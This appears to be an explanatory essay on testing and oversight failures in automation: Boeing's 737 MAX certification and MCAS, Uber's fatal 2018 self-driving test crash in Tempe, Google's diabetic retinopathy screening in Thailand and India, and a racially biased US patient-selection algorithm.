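The FAA lets manufacturers do part of its certification work. At Boeing, employees called authorised representatives checked designs on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries. The practical reason for this arrangement is that Boeing's engineers know the aircraft better than anyone at the agency. Each certification plan sets out how the manufacturer will show that part of the aircraft meets the rules. According to the House committee, the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 plans, or 87%, by November 2016.

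The FAA had intended to keep control of the safety analyses most relevant to MCAS. In December 2016 it accepted the stabiliser analysis and delegated its approval to Boeing. The next month it rejected a version of the flight computers' analysis that needed corrections, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

Some Boeing employees raised concerns about MCAS during its development. In December 2015, an authorised representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, another employee asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, and a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. A Boeing engineer also asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, but added that a pilot who fought MCAS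 could end up with the stabiliser badly out of position. The committee found that the representative who had raised concerns in 2016 did not report them to the FAA.

In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares this arrangement with AI companies that assess their own models.

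Keeping the work at the FAA would not necessarily have been enough. FAA managers overruled at least 18 of the agency's own officials and experts on a separate question, whether debris from a failed engine could damage the MAX's rudder cable. Information about MCAS was also scattered among FAA offices. The FAA wrote 88 papers on particular certification issues for the MAX, but none about MCAS. An international panel of aviation authorities believed that the FAA would probably have required one if its technical staff had fully understood the system.

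### Avoiding simulator training

Airlines save money if their pilots can move to a new aircraft without simulator training. Boeing made avoiding this training a design objective for the MAX and promised customers that their pilots wouldn't need it. Under a 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing had to reduce the price by at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and could buy 191 more, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

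This objective affected what Boeing told the regulator. Minutes of a June 2013 meeting include a warning that presenting MCAS as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". Employees decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, and an authorised representative agreed. That year, managers also rejected a second, computer-based way of checking airspeed, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led to simulator training.

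On the morning of 30 March 2016, Boeing's managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS. A few hours later, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. An FAA official who did not know about the redesign agreed. The House committee could not establish whether the technical pilot knew about the redesign, so the timing does not prove that he deceived the FAA. Either way, Boeing expected pilots to handle a malfunction of a system that most of them had never heard of.

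In August 2016 the FAA provisionally approved training without a simulator and estimated that pilots could complete the computer course in about two hours. Some airlines asked for more training. The chief technical pilot persuaded at least one of them not to use a simulator and later told a colleague that he had saved Boeing "a sick amount of $$$$". Simulator training might not have revealed the danger, since the sessions could have omitted the alarms that Boeing's tests left out. But it would have given many ordinary crews a chance to experience the fault before they had passengers on board.

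### Between the two crashes

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. Their first notices did not name MCAS, though Boeing described it in a message to airlines a few days later. Like the original assessment, this response relied on the assumption that pilots would identify the fault in time and follow the procedure.

In December 2018, Boeing told the FAA that it had not tested the combined effects of the alarms in a simulator. That month the FAA estimated that, without a repair, the MAX fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. If 15 crashes were spread evenly over 30 years, there would be one every two years, and the chance of a crash in the four and a half months between the two accidents would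 be about one in six. The true chance was probably lower because the fleet was still small, but the FAA was accepting a substantial risk on behalf of passengers who knew nothing about it.

### The case for blaming pilots and maintenance

Some writers put more weight on the airlines. William Langewiesche, a journalist and former pilot, argued in the *New York Times Magazine* in 2019 that poor airmanship played a large part in both crashes. The best evidence for this view is that the fault was survivable. MCAS had also activated on the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed, but that crew used the cutout switches and landed safely.

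But that crew had help from a third pilot travelling in the cockpit who, according to the House committee, recognised what was happening. Even so, MCAS had activated several times before the captain used the switches, and he turned them back on once before leaving them off. After landing, he reported some of the alerts but not the stabiliser's movement or his use of the switches, so the next crew lacked the most useful information.

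Pilot inexperience explains less about the two crashes than critics suggest. The Lion Air captain had more than 5,100 hours on 737s, and his first officer had more than 4,200. The Ethiopian Airlines captain had more than 5,500 but had reportedly not trained on the airline's MAX simulator, and his first officer had only 207 hours on 737s.

The Ethiopian crew also did much of what the notices recommended. After the second activation, they discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. But the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered electric adjustments to the stabiliser that were possible only with the switches back on. MCAS activated again five seconds later. Ethiopia's final report in 2022 blamed MCAS, but the US and French investigators objected that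 it gave too little attention to the crew's performance.

The evidence of poor maintenance is stronger for the Lion Air crash than for the Ethiopian Airlines crash. A mechanic fitted a second-hand sensor to the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed, and on the next two flights the sensor read about 20 degrees too high. He offered photographs as proof of the repair, but Indonesian investigators rejected them because they showed a different aircraft. The FAA later closed the Florida workshop that had rebuilt the sensor. The Ethiopian aircraft had no known technical problems before its last flight, although a whistleblower alleged that the airline kept unreliable maintenance records.

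Bad maintenance can explain why the Lion Air sensor gave wrong readings, but not why one faulty sensor could endanger the aircraft. The dispute about the pilots is harder to settle. AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms* quotes the NTSB's chairman on the gap between Boeing's and the FAA's assumptions and what the crews experienced, and adds that the 2019 report did not analyse the pilots' actions. Better flying might have saved either aircraft, but a safety assessment has to cover the pilots who will actually fly, and Boeing was selling the MAX worldwide on the promise that they would need little training.

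### What certification changed

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. It said Boeing should reassess the MAX, taking into account all the alerts that might accompany a fault, and other manufacturers should do the same for their airliners. The FAA should inform foreign regulators, develop methods for testing assumptions about pilots and write those methods into its rules. It should also set standards for systems that show pilots which problem to deal with first, and then require such systems.

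The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after several other countries had done so, and let it return in November 2020. The revised MCAS compares both sensors, activates only once for each high reading and cannot overpower a pilot who pulls on the column. Pilots must also train in a simulator, a requirement Boeing had spent years trying to avoid. In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, gave the FAA more control over who may represent it and introduced penalties for pressuring those representatives. It also set a two-year deadline after which new airliners would need modern crew-alerting systems. When two further versions of the MAX missed the deadline, Congress exempted them in return for smaller improvements, including another check on the angle of attack.

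The results have been mixed. An expert review ordered by Congress reported in February 2024 that Boeing had made it harder for managers to retaliate against authorised representatives, but had not ruled it out. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because Boeing workers had not refitted four bolts. Nobody died. The cause was a manufacturing error, so the accident is weak evidence about the new rules on pilots' reactions, but the NTSB criticised both Boeing's control of its factory and the FAA's oversight.

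Years without another MCAS accident would be only weak evidence that the assumptions have improved, since the original MAX carried passengers for 17 months before the first crash. A more direct check would be to put ordinary airline crews in a simulator with every alarm sounding and compare the slowest crews' response times with the time the manufacturer assumed.

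## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own sensors and driving software. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. Uber relied on her to correct a fault within seconds, as Boeing relied on pilots, but she was looking down and did not look up until about one second before the impact.

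The drive tested only the software. Uber's engineers regularly reviewed video from the road-facing cameras, but supervisors rarely looked at video from the camera facing the operator. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Its record of the car's speed and movement is especially reliable because Volvo's recorders matched Uber's data, but its record of how the software interpreted Herzberg comes only from Uber.

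### From detection to impact

The car sensed its surroundings with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software gave each object a label, such as "vehicle" or "bicycle", and predicted the object's path from where objects of that kind usually go and where this one had already been. The car was travelling at about 44 mph when it detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact.

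| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately along that lane and staying still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
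| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

A program needs at least two positions to work out which way something is moving. Whenever Uber's software reclassified Herzberg, it ignored her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. She was walking across the road, but the software kept predicting that she would stand still or travel along a lane. It planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but 0.3 seconds later steering around her was no longer possible.

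According to the more detailed description in the NTSB report, the software could label a person away from a crosswalk as a pedestrian, but it did not account for the possibility that the person might want to cross. It could still predict a crossing from the person's movement if it kept the same label long enough, which it failed to do with Herzberg. Another passage of the report makes the common claim that the software could not recognise a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, and gives this as the reason it never labelled Herzberg correctly.

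When the software finally detected an emergency, it held off braking for one second, a designed delay that Uber called "action suppression". The delay applied whenever avoiding a collision required decelerating at more than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. It gave the software time to check whether the hazard was real, or the operator time to take over. Uber wanted to prevent violent braking at false alarms, which was a reasonable concern because other vehicles had already rear-ended its self-driving test cars 25 times in 18 months.

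If hard braking could still prevent the crash after the pause, the car would brake hard. If not, the software would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, but it would not brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was traveling at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

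Removing the pause alone would have helped only a little, because of the limit on how quickly braking could build up:

7 m/s² ÷ 5 m/s³ = 1.4 seconds to reach full braking

By a rough calculation, a car that started braking immediately with 1.2 seconds left, within both limits, would have hit her at about 35 mph. Uber later raised the second limit to 20, which cuts the build-up to 0.35 seconds and would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph.

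The Volvo also came with its own automatic braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system on and 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, repeated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

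Uber knew that people crossed the road away from crosswalks. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians. Uber used motorised dummies to train operators to watch for them, but its software did not properly anticipate them.

### One operator instead of two

When the operator joined Uber in June 2017, two people rode in each test car. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. That autumn, Uber gave both jobs to one person in each car. It had installed a tablet that made note-taking simpler, and it told the NTSB that using one person per car allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

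The remaining operator had to watch the road and the software, keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, record events and take over in an emergency. Uber expected her to intervene only if a collision was imminent, not because the software had mislabelled something. But the tablet displayed the route and the car's movement, and the software gave no signal when it suppressed braking. An operator who saw Herzberg would have had to judge quickly whether the car would respond.

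The work was also repetitive. This operator had completed the 11.2-mile loop 73 times with the software driving. She worked in the evening and at night, and her previous shift had ended early that morning. The NTSB found no evidence that she was tired, so monotony is a more plausible influence than lack of sleep.

Uber banned operators from using phones while driving and could dismiss them for doing so, but it rarely checked the inward-facing video unless somebody had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking the rule, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Because Uber checked so rarely, the real number was probably higher. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash. She had never been disciplined and had received a performance award a few months earlier.

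Uber's self-driving group employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety. The head of operations handled safety as an additional duty and had no experience in safety management. The company also applied its own drug-testing rules loosely. It required a test before employment and after a crash, but the car's operator took neither. A police specialist who examined her at the scene saw no reason to test her, and the NTSB ruled out impairment as a factor.

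Uber's whole arrangement depended on operators paying attention. The company had cameras to check this and had caught 18 people not paying attention, but it still removed the second operator and did not introduce regular checks.

### Why people are poor backups for automation that rarely fails

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the weakness in this arrangement 35 years before the crash, with examples mainly from industrial plants and some from aircraft. Bainbridge argued that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks that cannot be automated. The operator must then monitor the machine and take over when it fails.

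Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even a highly motivated person can watch effectively for rare events for only about half an hour. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they mean. She concludes that an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring, although someone must then notice if the alarm fails.

Taking over is also difficult because skills fade without practice, and an operator who has not been controlling the process needs time to understand its current state. Plant operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this. Bainbridge argues that if a failure leaves only seconds, the response must be automatic. If designers cannot make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argues, they should not build the process. Uber did the opposite in Tempe,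 where its software handed over control with about one second left.

Better automation can make the problem worse. The NTSB uses the term automation complacency for inadequate monitoring by people who have come to trust a system, and it cites research showing that they detect failures less well when failures are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software makes a dangerous mistake on one trip in 1,000. The probability of completing 73 trips without one is:

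0.999⁷³ ≈ 0.93

About 93% of operators would complete those trips without encountering a dangerous mistake, however little they watched the road. They would learn from experience that looking away was safe. Bainbridge therefore suggests that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training.

But her half-hour limit doesn't fully explain this crash. A city street has more to look at than a steady control panel, and the operator's longest look away from the road, 26.5 seconds, came only about 15 minutes after she entered public roads. The operator had also put a phone in the centre console before setting off. Boredom over months of similar trips may have led her to do this, but it cannot have been caused by her attention fading during that night's drive.

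People can still be useful backups. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that designers treat human variability as a liability, even though few of their solutions would work without it. On the same trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, the software sounded a clear alert that it was disengaging, and the operator took control within three seconds. But if she had needed the same three seconds in the emergency, even an alert when the software began suppressing the braking would have come too late. She would have needed one when the car first detected something on the road and could not identify it.

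### What the investigators concluded

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software, "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". It then named three contributing failures by Uber's self-driving group:

- "inadequate safety risk assessment procedures"
- "ineffective oversight of vehicle operators"
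- a "lack of adequate mechanisms for addressing operators' automation complacency"

It called all three "a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and the Arizona Department of Transportation's "insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing".

The evidence about the phone is strong. Video shows the operator putting it in the console, out of the camera's view, about 15 minutes before the drive. Records show that her account streamed a television programme throughout the trip. She was looking down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, the final time for about five seconds, while the car travelled roughly 100 metres. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she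 had been using the tablet, but the tablet recorded no interaction at that time. Her lawyers later argued that she had only been listening to the programme and was checking work messages on her company phone.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond, and would probably have avoided her or hit her with less force. The released video makes the road look darker than it was. In a test at the same hour, a police officer could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away, although the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for. The NTSB's estimate is also for someone driving the car themselves, whereas Uber's operator had to decide whether the car would act first.

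Herzberg had methamphetamine in her blood at a level that strongly suggested impairment. But the brickwork on the median also encouraged people to cross there because it looked like a path, even though signs directed pedestrians to the crosswalk 380 feet away. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks.

Arizona did not require a company to submit a safety plan before testing a car with a person inside. At the federal level, safety reports were voluntary, and only 16 developers had submitted one by the time of the investigation, while 62 had permits to test in California. The NTSB recommended that the federal road-safety agency require these reports and evaluate them, and that Arizona require an application before allowing tests.

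### What happened to the operator and to Uber

Uber suspended the operator, then laid her off when it closed its Tempe operation in May 2018. In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

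Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there a week later. Uber also settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it used a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with a top speed of 25 mph. It put two people in each car again and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. A new camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the person behind the wheel looked away for several seconds. Uber also created an independent safety department and removed the pause before emergency braking.

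Uber reported that in a simulation of the crash, its new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. This shows that Uber had corrected the known fault, but it is weak evidence of how the software would handle situations the engineers had not yet seen. In December 2020, Uber agreed to sell its self-driving business to another developer, Aurora.

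### The moral crumple zone

The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people who operate automated systems can similarly protect the technology and its makers. She defines a moral crumple zone as a situation in which people wrongly assign responsibility to a human who had limited control over an automated system.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off cooling pumps, and early news reports blamed human error. But the control room had no direct display of the water level, which the operators needed to know, and managers had ignored problems with the filters for weeks. Elish objects to blaming only the operators, though she does not claim they made no mistakes.

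She expects people to assign such blame soon after a well-publicised accident, before investigators have finished. She contrasts this with the Therac-25, where the overdoses became public only after months of inquiries, when the manufacturer had already been blamed. In Tempe, the police chief told a reporter the day after the crash that Uber "would likely not be at fault", and did not rule out charges against the operator. Two days later, police released video of the operator looking down, but the NTSB did not describe the software's failures until two months after the crash.

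However, the operator doesn't fit the "limited control" part of the definition well. She had a clear view, working brakes and the authority to use them at any moment. The staff at Three Mile Island acted on misleading information, whereas she wasn't looking at the road. Kroll and colleagues recommend generally assuming that people who operate a system are trying in good faith to prevent failure. That is a sensible starting point for an investigation, but it is hard to maintain for someone who streamed a television programme while responsible for a moving car, unless her lawyers' account is correct.

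The concept fits the consequences of the crash better than its cause. Of the people and organisations the NTSB named, only the operator was convicted of a crime. Her conviction does not show that she was wrongly blamed, because a court can convict her for her own conduct without denying that others contributed. But Uber's managers faced no comparable judgment for their decisions, even though they had much more control over the risk. The operator could not restore the second operator, turn Volvo's braking back on or arrange for someone to check the video. Uber did all three within nine months of the crash, and also solved the radar conflict that had been its reason for switching off the Volvo system.

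## Two medical algorithms that performed well on their own measures

Algorithms that sort patients can harm them without any accident, for example by sending someone on a needless journey or leaving them off a list for extra care. Google's tool for detecting diabetic eye disease was very accurate in the laboratory, but in Thai clinics it rejected more than a fifth of the photographs nurses took. A US algorithm that selected patients for extra help predicted their medical costs accurately, but cost was a poor guide to illness because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients.

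The first tool was used in working conditions that its laboratory tests had left out. The problem with the second was much harder to see, because the figures its developers used to judge it already reflected a social inequality.

### Screening for diabetic eye disease in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It can cause blindness, which doctors can often prevent if they find the disease early. Thailand has too few doctors to look for it. According to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), the country has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 1,500 ophthalmologists, of whom 200 specialise in the retina, or one for every 22,500 patients. Half of these doctors work in Bangkok, while most people with diabetes live at least 100 km from the provincial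 hospitals where ophthalmologists usually practise.

In 2013, the health ministry set up a national screening programme in which nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to a doctor elsewhere. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how this worked before Google's tool arrived. Most nurses could tell that a retina looked abnormal but could not judge how severe the disease was. They emailed normal-looking pictures in batches covering several weeks, and the answers typically took another week or two. Some nurses sent worrying pictures by instant message but still usually waited days for a reply.

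Google's tool was meant to give a result while the patient was still in the clinic, and it performed extremely well in laboratory tests. In a 2016 test on US photographs, it caught 90.3% of cases (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 98.1% of people without the disease (its specificity). At a more cautious setting, its sensitivity was 97.5% and its specificity 93.4%. In 2019, Google tested it on photographs from Thailand, where it would be used, so the test covered local eyes and cameras. For moderate or worse disease, its sensitivity was 96.9% and its specificity 95.6%.

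All these figures describe how well the tool graded photographs. It also had a filter that refused to grade pictures of poor quality, and a filter of this kind can make accuracy look better than the service patients receive. Suppose a clinic takes 100 pictures, of which 80 are clear and 20 are blurred, and a program grades 95% of the clear ones and 70% of the blurred ones correctly:

- If it grades everything, it gets 76 + 14 = 90 right, an accuracy of 90%.
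- If it rejects the blurred pictures, it gets 76 of 80 right, an accuracy of 95%.

Accuracy has gone up, but 14 fewer patients have a correct result. Withholding uncertain results can still be the right choice, since a patient given a false all-clear could lose her sight. That depends on what the clinic does with the 20 people who have no result.

### What happened in eleven clinics

Alongside a trial of the tool's accuracy, Google's researchers regularly visited 11 clinics in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai over eight months to observe and interview nurses. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the tool rejected more than a fifth of the images. Engineers had trained it on high-quality scans, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light.

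Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was a burden for anyone who had no car or could not easily take time off work. The nurses were frustrated, especially when they could see no sign of disease in a rejected image and thought the trip was pointless. Some nurses spent time retaking or editing the images.

The tool also ran on remote computers, so the clinic had to upload each photograph over its internet connection. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since six in the morning and that the clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours. That is 12 minutes per patient, far slower than nurses could take photographs. The tool could in principle return a result in under ten minutes, but people at the back of the queue still had to wait for everyone ahead of them.

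None of these accounts reports that a patient lost her sight because of the tool. The documented harms are delays, travel, lost work and worry. A patient who could not attend the second appointment might also have gone without a diagnosis, but the published observations do not show how often this happened.

Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, writes that Google's team responded by having eye specialists review the rejected images together with the patient's medical records, so that only those who needed a referral received one. This spared patients some journeys, but it returned part of the work to the specialists whose shortage was the reason for buying such a tool. Still, the team noticed a problem and acted on it during the study, whereas AECL, the maker of the Therac-25, had answered a similar warning from a hospital by explaining why its machine could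 not be at fault.

Several nurses told Beede and colleagues that doctors dismissed their assessments ("They don't believe us", one said), and they hoped the tool's results would support them. Others expected to learn from it. Beede told MIT Technology Review about a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool. Google was studying its own product, so its report of the problems is more persuasive than its anecdotes about the benefits. The study also covered only eleven clinics in two provinces, too few to show how often the problems or benefits occurred across Thailand.

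Michael Abramoff, an eye doctor who runs a company with a competing system, raised a different objection to the way developers test such tools. He told the same magazine that human doctors often disagree, and that a tool should fit into a process in which people discuss uncertain cases. The original Thai procedure allowed no such discussion, because a nurse who thought a rejected picture was good enough could not overrule the filter.

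### What the later trial measured

The accuracy trial covered nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, report on 7,651 patients who received the tool's result in real time. A panel of retina specialists determined the correct diagnosis, and regional specialists also checked every image as a safety measure.

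| Sight-threatening disease | Google's tool | Regional specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |

The tool found more of the dangerous cases than the specialists did, with about the same rate of false alarms. This is strong evidence because it comes from patients in working clinics rather than from an archive. But the accuracy figures exclude ungradable images, and Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* (2026), a review article, reports that 8% to 39% of images in the trial were rejected. The trial referred 31.5% of all patients, for eye disease, poor eyesight or ungradable pictures.

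In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a comment published with the trial, Yuan and Lee (2022) pointed out that the trial had not shown that patients were more likely to attend a referral if they heard about it on the spot, or that the tool saved staff time. They also noted that specialists had checked every image, whereas Thailand's ordinary programme uses graders who are not retina specialists, and that even a correctly referred patient might go untreated if the local hospital had no capacity.

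Attendance could easily matter more than accuracy. Suppose 1,000 people have sight-threatening disease. With the sensitivities in the table, the tool would identify 914 of them and the specialists 848. If 60% of patients attended in either case, the tool would bring in about 40 more people for treatment:

(914 − 848) × 0.60 ≈ 40

If an immediate result raised attendance to 80%, however, the tool would bring in 731 people, compared with 509 under the old arrangement. Most of that gain of 222 people would come from higher attendance. Long journeys after rejected images could instead lower attendance and eliminate the gain.

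Later trials have begun to measure this. The review in Retinal Physician describes a randomised trial among young people with diabetes, in which every patient offered AI screening at the clinic completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred elsewhere. The trial's design explains part of the difference, because the first group was already where the examination took place. But the result shows how many patients can miss an examination when a health service asks them to make a second trip.

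### A better test of the eye tool, and who could have designed it

A fairly simple technical test would have shown that the tool rejected images before it reached the clinics. Google could have collected every picture nurses took during ordinary working sessions, counted each rejection as a failure to give a result, and timed the process from taking the picture to receiving the result over the clinic's own connection. The 2019 test on Thai photographs checked the grading but did not reproduce a busy morning with a slow connection.

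Even this improved test would have produced only a rejection rate and a waiting time. To recognise the harm to patients, someone also had to know that a rejected image meant an automatic referral and that the specialist might be a day's journey away. The nurses knew about the light and the queues, the engineers knew how strict the filter was, and the officials who ran the screening programme knew the distances. An engineer who knew only about the filter could reasonably have thought a strict one was the safe option.

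Regulators did not require such a test. According to MIT Technology Review, the US Food and Drug Administration's standards and the European CE mark, which allowed Google to use the tool in Thailand, focused mainly on accuracy. Neither explicitly required evidence that patients would be better off.

The Thai case involved two of the three kinds of testing failure. Laboratory tests relied on a wrong assumption about the pictures the tool would receive, and nobody had tested how a rejected picture would affect a patient. The third kind, ignoring a known danger, did not occur, because the researchers were in the clinics to see the problem and had the authority to change the procedure.

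### The same tool in India

Current practice is better in some respects. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) checked how Google's tool performed after screening about 600,000 people in the state of Tamil Nadu. They randomly sampled 4,537 patients, with one photograph each, from 45 sites between 2019 and 2023. Three US ophthalmologists graded each image. Many of the researchers worked for Google or its sister company Verily, and they believed the study was the first large one of its kind for an approved AI device in eye care.

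Among gradable images, the tool detected 97.0% of cases of severe or proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stages. It graded four cases too low, as moderate, but that was still enough for a referral, so the study reports a "clinically important miss rate" of 0%. With no misses in a sample of 146 cases, a standard rule of thumb puts the highest plausible miss rate at about 3 ÷ 146, or 2%. That is still very good, but at that rate the programme would have missed several hundred patients in addition to the 22,200 advanced cases that Brant and colleagues estimate it has referred. The study also used only images on which all three graders eventually agreed, which may have removed some of the hardest ones.

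The tool still rejected many images that specialists could grade. It could not grade 20.9% of the photographs, whereas the ophthalmologists could not grade 13.1%, a difference of 351 pictures in the sample. If the sample represents everyone screened, specialists could have graded the pictures of at least 46,000 people whose images the tool rejected. The tool rejected 32.5% of images from people over 60 and 14.9% of those from younger people. Brant and colleagues suggest that older patients more often have clouded eyes or pupils that do not open wide enough.

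The Indian programme referred anyone with an ungradable image of at least one eye. If each eye has a 20.9% chance of rejection and the two chances are independent, the share of patients with at least one rejection is:

1 − (0.791 × 0.791) ≈ 0.37

The true figure is probably lower, because a person with one cloudy eye often has two, and because staff took up to three pictures of each eye. If every picture failed, staff widened the patient's pupils with eye drops and tried again. This sensible change to the working procedure required no change to the software.

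Brant and colleagues explain that Google set the quality filter to protect grading accuracy, and that each institution could adjust it. They acknowledge that rejected images place significant burdens on patients and health services. But they count a case as caught when the tool refers the patient, and do not report how many patients reached a hospital or received treatment. Five years after the Thai field study, there was still much better published evidence about the images than about what happened to the patients.

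Company figures can be even less informative. Google Research describes partnerships in which patients receive a diagnosis "in as little as two minutes". That is the best case, so a clinic with a slow connection can learn little from it about its own waiting times. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports a similar gap between laboratory and use for chatbots, which identified medical problems with 95% accuracy in the laboratory but gave worse results than a Google search when volunteers questioned them.

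### Choosing patients for extra care in the United States

Many US health systems run programmes that give extra help to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so the health systems use software to predict which patients will need the help most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used commercial product. SCAN Health Plan's slides about the research, *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, say the product covered 70 million patients a year.

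The organisations wanted to find people who were going to be ill. The software instead predicted how much each person's care would cost and used the prediction as a risk score. Cost was a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure. It was a plausible choice because care for sick people generally costs more than care for healthy people, and insurers already hold detailed records of what they pay.

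The cost of a person's care depends on how much care they receive as well as how ill they are. Someone who is very ill may have low costs because they have no nearby clinic or cannot leave work for an appointment. Black patients in the United States have less access to care, so the health system spends less on them than on White patients with the same needs.

### Two patients with the same illnesses

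Two invented patients show how accurate predictions can produce this result. Anna, who is White, and Brenda, who is Black, both have diabetes, high blood pressure and failing kidneys. On an imaginary scale of illness, each scores 12 points. Anna sees her doctors whenever she needs to, while Brenda often has to miss appointments. The annual cost of each patient's care is:

cost = illness × spending per point of illness

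| | Anna | Brenda |
|---|---|---|
| Illness | 12 points | 12 points |
| Spending per point | $1,000 | $600 |
| Actual cost | $12,000 | $7,200 |
| Predicted cost | $11,900 | $7,300 |
| Error in the prediction | $100 | $100 |
| Selected, if the programme takes patients above $10,000 | Yes | No |

The predictions are nearly perfect for both women. A developer who compared them with the bills would find no sign of bias, even when checking Black and White patients separately. The algorithm needs no information about race to produce this outcome, because the difference is already in the spending.

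A patient in Anna's position reaches the $10,000 threshold with 10 points of illness, while a patient in Brenda's position needs about 17 ($10,000 ÷ $600 ≈ 16.7). So if one patient from each group has a score of exactly $10,000, the Black patient is much sicker. Better predictions would not help, because even a perfect forecast of costs would select Anna and leave Brenda out.

### What Obermeyer and colleagues found

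Obermeyer and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score, based on evidence such as the number of active chronic conditions and signs of uncontrolled illness. According to slides published by SCAN Health Plan, this held at any score, and the algorithm predicted costs accurately.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* estimates that removing the disparity would raise the share of patients in the extra-care programme who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. In a programme with 1,000 places, the number of Black patients would rise from 177 to 465. By this estimate, the bias had excluded more than half of the Black patients who would otherwise have qualified.

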